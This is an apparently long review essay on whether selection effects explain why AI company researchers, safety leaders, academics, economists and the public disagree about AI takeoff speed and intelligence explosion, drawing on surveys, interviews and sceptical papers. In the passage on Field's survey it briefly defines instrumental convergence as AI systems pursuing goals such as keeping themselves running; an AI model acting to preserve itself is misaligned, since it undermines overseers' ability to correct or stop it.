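In January 2025, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that scepticism got plenty of media coverage but little rigorous scholarly treatment, so they reconstructed several popular objections themselves. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Another is that humanity will have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe, though this objection is weaker if takeoff is fast. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so someone on the other side of the debate helped put the sceptics' case into scholarly form.

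The philosopher David Thorstad wrote a full-length critique of the case for takeoff, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2022 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this requires extraordinary, sustained growth, and that its defenders, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, have given too little evidence for such growth. He doubts that growth would continue at that rate because good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, one slow part of the research process can hold up all the others, and chips will eventually run into physical limits. He also points out that in tasks such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

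His point about ideas shows why believers remain unpersuaded. Thorstad relies on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 20 times over that period. If researchers had been programs running on those chips, and each doubling had also doubled their number, the workforce would have grown about a million-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase needed. Rising difficulty alone would not have stopped such a loop. Thorstad's point about slow parts is a better objection, because the calculation assumes that chip research needs only more researchers, but it also needs factories, machinery and time for experiments.

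In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to be slow because organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners, for example, got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their factories. This is a strong objection to a fast takeoff measured by economic output, as in Christiano's definition. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion inside one AI company, which could advance far before anyone else adopted the technology.

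Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan addressed that possibility in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That gap would slow the feedback loop if research depends heavily on judgements that nobody can check quickly, but it might hardly matter if most of the work is experiments with measurable results. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

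With years to work on the case for a fast takeoff, a few sceptics have moved from general suspicion to objections about particular steps, much as the Samotsvety forecasters predicted. The claim that sceptics never engage with the case is therefore out of date. The change supports the selection explanation for why such objections were once so scarce, though it doesn't show that the objections are sound.

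Several of these critics worked at institutions that took AI risk very seriously. Garfinkel criticised Bostrom's book while working at the institute that Bostrom directed, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI, published his interview. Thorstad wrote his critique at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, before moving to Vanderbilt University. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute supported Sempere, although he wrote in a personal capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor were at Princeton University, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their 2025 essay. They had less reason to please funders who worry about AI, but they had written a book called *AI Snake Oil* and had a reputation as sceptics to maintain.

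These employers and funders evidently tolerated dissent. But they mostly hire people who already think advanced AI deserves years of study, so even from the sceptical literature we can learn little about researchers who heard the argument once, dismissed it and went back to their work.

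## Surveys that compare groups closer to and further from the question

Surveys can reach people whose views never get into print. A researcher who dismisses the idea of a fast takeoff is unlikely to write an essay about it, but might spend fifteen minutes on a questionnaire. Surveys also let investigators compare people who work close to the question with people who don't. Most surveys have asked when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, and few have asked how fast it will improve afterwards.

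### A gap of two decades

AI Impacts looked for selection among forecasters of human-level AI in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who try to build machines with human-level ability of every kind, expected success about two decades sooner at the median than other AI researchers did. Those other researchers expected it several decades sooner than people outside the field. The predictions were about timelines, not takeoff speed, and the samples were tiny, with statements since 2000 coming from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people.

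AI Impacts treated the two-decade gap as the most that selection could explain. It reasoned that other likely causes, such as wishful thinking and the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, would also make AGI researchers' forecasts too early, and so would explain part of the gap.

Two decades is an upper limit on the selection effect only if nothing else makes AGI researchers' forecasts later, and AI Impacts conceded that their expertise might. If selection made their forecasts 30 years earlier and familiarity with the obstacles made them 10 years later, the observed gap would be only 20 years. Two decades is therefore a rough guess at the size of the selection effect, which could be larger.

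The figure also describes an earlier period. When AI Impacts made the comparison, AGI was an unusual specialty, and choosing it was strong evidence of what a person expected. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic now all aim to build general AI, so a person can join the effort for the salary or the interesting work.

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, a separate AI Impacts page, covers the forecasts people choose to announce. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has an urgent reason to say so, and publishers like alarming books. Predictions that human-level AI won't arrive by a given date also tend to go unrecorded. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others won't, so someone collecting predictions will find only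 the early ones. Takeoff forecasts probably have the same problem, because a writer who expects gradual improvement has no dramatic event to describe.

Surveys should suffer less from this selection bias than public statements do, since everyone who takes part has to answer. AI Impacts found that the median date predicted in public statements was less than a decade earlier than the median in surveys. But that comparison can't detect a bias that affects both. About half of the surveys of AI researchers on its list had polled AGI researchers in particular, so the same self-selected group influenced the surveys too.

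### Questions about takeoff itself

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups what would happen after human-level AI (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They told respondents to assume that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30.

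One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many people were critical of bold claims about progress. Another had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The last two columns of the table give each group's median probability.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
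|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 5% | 50% |

People at the AGI conferences were much more confident than the most-cited authors that machines would far surpass humans within 30 years of reaching human-level AI. But even they thought this was improbable within two years, which is closer to what most writers mean by a fast takeoff. The two groups disagreed much less about when human-level AI would arrive, with median dates of 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of it.

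Müller and Bostrom reported an overall median of 75 percent for the 30-year question, which is higher than the median in three of the four groups. The AGI attendees raised it by replying at a high rate. They were 20 percent of the people invited but 42 percent of those who answered. We can roughly correct for this by averaging the four group medians and weighting each group by its share of invitations instead of its share of answers, which lowers the average from 70 percent to 62 percent. Uneven response rates may therefore have added about eight points to the overall median, not counting any selection inside the groups.

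Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics would stay away, so their invitation asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise futile. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list and pressed them by email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level AI sooner than was typical for their group, and Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. But the other 25 still didn't answer, and someone with views as firm as Dreyfus's is unlikely to respond to a reminder. The check also compared only answers about timelines.

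AI Impacts has since asked a much wider group about an intelligence explosion. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the latest edition with published results is from October 2023. For that edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15 percent).

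One question presented the argument for an explosion, which is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct. Respondents also made forecasts assuming that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20 percent within 2 years of that point and 80 percent within 30. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 percent within 2 years and 60 percent within 30.

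These medians have hardly changed since 2016, when the only difference was that the 60 percent figure was 50 percent. Timelines changed much more. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. AI researchers as a group evidently came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner without becoming more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion after it. A difference between groups in timelines is therefore a poor proxy for a difference in their views on takeoff.

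Grace and colleagues compared groups of respondents on timelines and risk, but not on the questions about an intelligence explosion. Their nearest measure of closeness to the subject was how much thought respondents said they had given it. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median 9 percent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warned that thinking about the subject may improve predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are worried, and the figures fit both explanations.

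### The people who didn't answer

About five in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. When AI Impacts posted the results online, one reader suggested that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey. If opinion strongly affected participation in this way, the results would greatly overstate how concerned researchers are.

Katja Grace replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, which should attract people whatever they think of takeoff. Only 15 percent of the people who opened the survey (492 people) left without answering anything, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

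She also excluded respondents who had given more than a little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median risk of extinction was still 5 percent, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure. The check is less useful for testing whether people who find the subject silly ignored the email. They would have had to guess the survey's topic, but some could have done so because the invitation linked to earlier editions and named the researchers' affiliations.

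A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have skipped the survey because of their opinions, though she doubted the share was that high. If the share were 10 percent and all of these people rejected a view that half of the respondents hold, about 46 percent of the researchers contacted would hold it, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. That correction is small, but it depends on most non-respondents having simply been busy.

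Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. The survey therefore underrepresents the people most likely to work near the leading AI systems. Among respondents, though, industry and academic researchers gave the same median risk of extinction, and senior researchers gave much the same answers as junior ones. Because the comparison with non-respondents covers only careers, it can't show whether academics who answered think like those who didn't.

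Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take the survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who fear extinction, and he objected to being asked to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Most of the takeoff questions in both survey projects begin with that kind of assumption. A researcher who thinks such machines will never exist has no natural way to answer them, and may decline the survey as Dietterich did.

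Other people don't respond for reasons that have less to do with their opinions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose members often regard talk of distant catastrophes as a distraction from present harms. Even a perfect response rate would not have included people who publish only there. Nor do people who respond always approve of the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation.

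### Familiarity with the arguments

Someone can have thought "a lot" about advanced AI without having met particular arguments about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked more directly what people knew. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, then said how much they agreed with statements about advanced AI.

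Many of them barely knew the ideas of AI safety. For example, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence," the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. The people least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concluded that efforts to explain AI safety should begin with the basic concepts.

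That advice makes sense if learning the concepts causes concern. But Trammell's model of people who drop out predicts the same correlation between knowledge and concern even if nobody is persuaded, because researchers who find the first argument weak stop reading before they learn the vocabulary. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry engineers and researchers 3.6. People who build AI systems were no more worried than academics, so working closely with the technology is evidently different from being close to the arguments about its dangers. However, only 18 respondents worked in industry and 10 in safety, and most of those 10 came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated.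 Field's statements dealt with risk and with whether AGI was too far off to worry about, so the answers do not show how fast anyone expected a takeoff to be.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for forecasts every month. The institute looked for highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential policy specialists. At launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

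The expert groups mostly didn't differ in their forecasts, though they should have if people chose their professions according to their expectations about AI. The institute compared pairs of expert groups on questions where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress, which gave 408 comparisons in the first three rounds. The difference was statistically significant in 32 of them, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. This is good evidence against a large gap between, for example, economists who follow AI and people in the AI industry.

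The panel is weaker evidence about the professions its members come from. An economist who agrees to forecast AI every month probably finds the subject more important than most economists do, and an industry researcher who has time to take part may be less typical of researchers at the frontier companies. This selection can make groups on a panel look alike even when their professions disagree. With about 70 people in most groups, the comparisons could also miss modest differences.

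The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts and more in 21 percent. The institute weighted these participants to match the US population, but most had been especially engaged in its previous research. People with no interest in forecasting might differ from the experts even more.

One LEAP question that could be mistaken for a measure of takeoff asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In a slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. The average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent to choose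 the slow one. The institute first reported the 23 percent as the average expert's probability that the rapid scenario would happen, and corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error in November 2025.

A predicted share of votes differs from a probability, so panellists with different beliefs can give the same answer. One who answers 23 percent might feel sure that 23 percent of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario whatever happens, because some people always see more progress than others do. Another might think there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. The right answer also depends on who is on the panel, so selection affects the forecast itself. And the question is about what AI can do by 2030, so even someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 and a takeoff lasting three months would vote against the rapid scenario.

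The panel's fourth round of questions dealt more directly with takeoff. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute designed the round around the claim that AI-driven research will lead to an explosion of AI capabilities. The questions covered AI research and development, along with technology companies' valuations, hiring and construction of computing infrastructure. Such questions have the advantage that events will settle them, but a high valuation could mean that investors expect either a capabilities explosion or steady profits.

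The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters did not choose a career in AI, so their earlier date is evidence against the idea that experts give earlier dates than the public only because optimists go into AI.

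The panel also forecast a much broader milestone, when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who expects AI to do a day's programming by 2030 but not to match top professionals in all these occupations until 2050 seems to expect fairly gradual progress. This is only an inference, because the median dates may come from different people and a fast takeoff could begin after a long delay.

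Anthropic's October 2026 comparison of its staff with US adults found a far larger gap than LEAP found between professions. On a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figures were 91 percent for staff and 39 percent for US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about how far progress would continue, which makes it less likely that the gap arose simply because the public underrated existing models. To find out how much selection contributed, Anthropic could ask new recruits the same question before their first day and again a year later, and also ask applicants who took jobs elsewhere.

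### A survey of safety leaders

People who run AI safety organisations are at the opposite end from the general public. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, polled people they described as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25 percent. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers were between 2031 and 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

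That date is 14 years earlier than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues reported for AI researchers. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the AI researchers had moved their own forecast by almost as much between 2022 and 2023. More than two years of rapid progress separated the two surveys, so the forecasts of the summit's guests and the researchers might have been closer if both groups had been surveyed at the same time.

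LEAP provides a fairer comparison because the institute polled its members only two or three months after the summit survey. Their median date of 2050 is 17 years later than the summit's. The milestones differ, since LEAP's requires AI to beat very good professionals and the summit's includes physical work. Several attendees said that including physical work made their dates later. But these differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain 17 years. Much of the gap probably reflects who was invited to the summit, though the guests may have formed their views through long study beforehand.

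Several readers objected that the invitation list had largely determined the answers. One critic said the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a cluster of views, told them to read memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented the poll as agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the meeting had selected for certain views, but said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. The published results also came with a warning that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserved attention.

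Another critic named five groups with distinctive views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of the groups were decently represented. The critic suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the consensus from each group, which is a better test than counting attendees. A few such people would hardly change a median, but they could show whether the other guests had answers to their objections.

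For these reasons, the spread of answers is more informative than the median. The summit guests' estimates of existential risk ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so even people professionally committed to the problem can disagree widely about its size. Selection may explain why no guest gave a figure near zero, but it doesn't explain why their estimates differed so much.

People who choose to attend an event can be an even more strongly selected group than people an organiser invites. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who completed a questionnaire before a public event at Harvard University gave a median chance of about 50 percent that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The paper attributes this difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly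 to changes in the wording and answer options and to more than two years of progress in AI. The Harvard audience was also more pessimistic than the safety leaders, although the questions differed, so people can hold extreme views about AI risk without working on it.

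## Interviews with company and academic researchers about an intelligence explosion

Surveys measure how much groups disagree but seldom record their reasons. In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, asking the reasons for their views on AI that automates AI research and the intelligence explosion that might follow. Earlier interview studies were smaller. David Owen interviewed eight researchers, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* drew on interviews with five.

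Field and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at nonprofits. All seven company employees were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students, so comparing companies with universities partly means comparing established researchers with students.

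### A clear path or major obstacles

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) asked company and academic researchers whether a fairly clear, continuous path already led to automated AI research or whether large obstacles remained. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Of the 21 participants who gave a clear answer, 12 expected existing trends in scaling (training with ever more computing power and data) to produce AI that can match human AI researchers.

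Some interviewees did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, since even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But the student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

The divide is about whether AI research can be automated, which is a separate question from how fast a takeoff would be. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that people wrongly imagined self-improvement would suddenly start working one day, when it was already happening gradually. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive progress. Only 14 participants had never worked at one of the companies, so at least two of the 11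 current and former company researchers must have shared those doubts.

The doubts were mostly about particular constraints. Eleven participants mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas. Two of them thought AI would easily generate ideas but struggle to pick out the good ones.

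Participants agreed more about the danger. Twenty of the 25, including at least four of the nine academics, counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

With so few interviewees, even a large difference between groups could be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If employers made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in 18.

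### Who got into the sample

Field found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "AI R&D Automation" and writing to people who had built tools for automated research or argued for or against an explosion. Eight came from workshops at two machine-learning conferences, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through referrals and professional contacts, some of them from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

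The study recruited people through search terms and workshops, so it could only reach those who already thought the subject worth their time. The search would have missed the unconvinced researchers Garfinkel described, because they have published nothing on the subject. The academics in the study were therefore probably more interested in self-improving AI than most of their colleagues, and the real divide between companies and universities may be wider than Field found.

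The safety programme's network could have the opposite effect. A company researcher with friends in AI safety is more likely than other staff to worry about an intelligence explosion, and perhaps to expect one. If Field reached many of the company researchers through this network, the study exaggerates how far companies and universities differ and how many company researchers see automated research as an urgent risk. The participant table lists each person's type of employer but not how Field found them, so readers can't tell how large this effect is.

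Field also asked participants to recommend people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. This helps to collect a range of arguments, but it makes the sample a poor guide to how common each opinion is. If nine believers and one sceptic each recommended someone who disagreed with them, the sample would grow to ten believers and ten sceptics. Field and colleagues accept that their sample was not random and do not claim a consensus among AI researchers. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 157 did not take part, and this alone means that almost any balance of opinion was possible among those invited.

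### How an AI model sorted the answers

Field developed the list of themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Field used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to place each person in a category such as "clear path" or "major obstacles". Field gave Claude one anonymised transcript per session, with instructions to extract relevant quotations and either choose a category or mark the position as unclear.

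The published example of these instructions to Claude also included the participant's type of organisation. That example concerned whether companies would release research-capable models to the public, but Field and colleagues describe the instructions for other questions as similar. People often say inconsistent things in an hour of conversation, and a model that has learned to associate AI companies with enthusiasm and universities with doubt might classify unclear answers to match, which would exaggerate the divide the study reports.

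One check would be to swap the workplace labels on some transcripts and see how many classifications change. This would work better than removing the labels, because people would still reveal where they work when they talk about their jobs. Outsiders may never be able to swap the labels, because the consent script promised that the team would delete the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete.

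### Reasons for the divide

Interviewees suggested three explanations, which Field summarises as selection, proximity to progress and hype. Their descriptions of daily work also point to the influence of colleagues.

Company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies, which offer enormous salaries, large research budgets and a chance to influence the technology. But one of them mentioned colleagues who did not believe in human-level AI and still discussed these questions at work, so the selection can't be complete. The best evidence of selection would be what each person expected before taking the job. Field opened the interviews by asking what had brought people to their research, but the paper does not compare their earlier and later beliefs.

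The participant who put most weight on first-hand experience had heard colleagues recall how the objections people raised two and four years earlier had turned out to be false. That is a good reason to distrust new objections of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would require progress to accelerate rather than just continue.

If company researchers differ from academics mainly because they see new models some months earlier, academics should come to agree with them once those models are public. Twenty-two of the 25 interviews covered what milestones or evidence would substantially change the participant's view, and AI has since passed some of those milestones. Field could interview the academics who named them again. If they now agree with the company researchers, differences in knowledge probably explained much of the gap. If they have found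 new objections instead, the gap probably had some other cause.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop for people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to extremely advanced AI or slower progress that would level off early. Each camp could fit the same evidence to its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence and the other to poor software tools. As AI took over more research tasks, one side could expect the process to speed up, while the other could reply that the remaining tasks were the hard ones. If the same evidence supports both readings, seeing more of it inside a company may not convert many doubters, who could raise new objections, and the assumptions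 people bring matter more.

Colleagues could strengthen those assumptions. Participants told Field et al. that people at similar institutions tended to share their views, and a professor said that in universities "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." These accounts cover more people than the 25 interviewed, but only secondhand. They also leave unclear whether colleagues influenced each other or joined the same institution because they already agreed.

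Financial interest affects both company and academic researchers. Companies have investors to impress, while one company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Anonymity gave participants less reason to exaggerate, but self-interest could still bias what they sincerely believed.

A professor from China reported that people there were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make useful, profitable products. Like staff in Silicon Valley, staff at those companies see AI improve from the inside and gain from excitement about it. If they are sceptical, this closeness and financial interest can't be enough to produce the views common in Silicon Valley. Culture and recruitment would then look more important, but the evidence of scepticism comes from a few people's impressions of a large industry.

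The belief that AI research will soon be automated certainly extends beyond the seven company researchers Field interviewed. In July 2026, a large group of company employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that companies "could be close to automating AI research."

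Employees who disagreed with the statement had no opposing statement to sign, so the number of signatures does not show what share of staff agree with it. A 28 July copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, with 533 from Anthropic and only 191 from Google, a far larger company. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, which presumably made it easier for their staff to sign, yet 267 people on the list still withheld their names. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories also disagreed with one another.

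### Researchers who had left the companies

The four participants who had left frontier companies held mixed views on the path to automated research. They offer a partial test of the explanations for the usual company view because they had chosen to join a company and had seen its progress from the inside, but no longer had the same colleagues or salary. People who leave should mostly keep the company view if selection and inside knowledge produce it, but drift towards the academics' view if colleagues and pay do.

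However, former employees are also a self-selected group. An employee who stops believing that the company will transform the world has less reason to stay, so doubt may cause the departure instead of following from it. Others leave because they have come to fear what the company is building. Former employees may also still own shares in the company and see their old colleagues, and their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date.

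At least two of the four still took rapid progress very seriously. One was the participant who stressed first-hand experience. Another told Field and colleagues that whoever automated AI research first might gain permanent control over the future of AI.

Four people are too few to settle much. If 80 percent of all former company researchers saw a clear path, a random sample of four would split evenly 15 percent of the time, and it would do so just as often if only 20 percent saw one. A study that interviewed several hundred employees and then followed those who left would be much more informative, particularly if it recorded why they left.

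### Conference authors in 2022

Vael Gates's 2022 conversations with 97 AI researchers, mostly conference authors, reached many of the people Field's search terms would miss. In a talk that June, Gates (2022) said that the first email to researchers did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample. People who found the subject silly therefore had no special reason to decline. The conversations were about timelines and risk, not takeoff speed, and they reflect opinion from before the release of ChatGPT made such questions familiar.

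About 76 percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only about 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, and some of those could not have defined it. Most had never thought about what the world would look like in 50 years. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind knew about alignment, so familiarity with it already differed between those companies and the rest of the field.

Gates also picked five people, generally senior researchers at particular organisations, whose opinions on safety seemed especially useful. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) acknowledged that these five had thought about alignment far more than the conference authors and argued more carefully. An interviewer who spoke only to such people would think that AI researchers in general knew the subject well.

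*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) found little sign of the divide that Field later reported. Among the conference authors, academics and industry researchers were about equally receptive to the arguments about risk, and industry researchers leaned only weakly towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The two studies are compatible because Gates's "industry" category included every kind of company, and few companies build frontier models. Together they suggest that the divide is between a handful of companies and everyone else, rather than between industry and academia.

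Among 67 academics, those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments about risk (a correlation of 0.37). Gates looked at many correlations without adjusting for their number, so some will have appeared by chance. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that only marginal academics take these arguments seriously.

Gates also recorded whether the conversations changed anyone's mind, which most surveys can't do. Of 58 researchers with a recorded answer, 24 (41 percent) said they had changed their minds about something. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, and if none of the 39 without a recorded answer did, the share falls to 25 percent. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Forty-two of them said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had taken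 some new action at work.

A "lasting effect" could be in either direction, but the researchers' answers about timing suggest which way people moved. Thirty researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, and nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of the nine, and all four had said "never" first. The change was often small, since four of the nine put the date more than 200 years away.

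Even people who never chose to study the subject can clearly be persuaded. But Gates presented the case for concern and argued with many of the objections, and people who hear mainly one side tend to move towards it whether or not it is right. To estimate informed opinion, an interviewer would have to present the best sceptical arguments with equal energy and ask about takeoff itself. Interviewers can change their minds too. After 25 conversations with believers and sceptics, Field found the case for concern harder to dismiss than at the start.

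## Whether economists are selected for scepticism

Selection can also leave a group more sceptical than informed people would be. Economists are the most important case to check, because governments listen to them and most doubt that AI will bring explosive growth. Their doubts are mostly about the economy rather than how fast AI improves, so an economist can expect an intelligence explosion and still forecast ordinary growth.

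### What economists can publish

Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, argue that their fellow economists prefer "hard" methods, George Akerlof's term, too strongly. Economists prefer mathematics to verbal argument, numbers to interviews, and proof of cause and effect to general explanation. Nearly all academic economics papers are therefore theoretical, describing an abstract mechanism; empirical, measuring the effect of a particular event or policy; or structural, combining a theory with estimates from data. A paper on how growth might develop over the rest of this century fits none of these types.

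Economists have written a lot about automation, unemployment and inequality, but little about self-improving machines. Empirical economists rely on data that usually cover only a few decades, and theorists build models to explain those data. To study growth after an intelligence explosion, an economist would have to combine recent evidence, subjective forecasts and theoretical argument, and Noy and Noy expect journals to find the result too speculative. Several of the most prominent economists had written about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, but at the end of 2022 the papers that Noy and Noy listed were all still working papers or book chapters. Publishing in one of the five leading journals helps an economist's career more than any other achievement, so Noy and Noy call research on humanity's long-term future "a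 bad career move" for PhD students who want a permanent university post.

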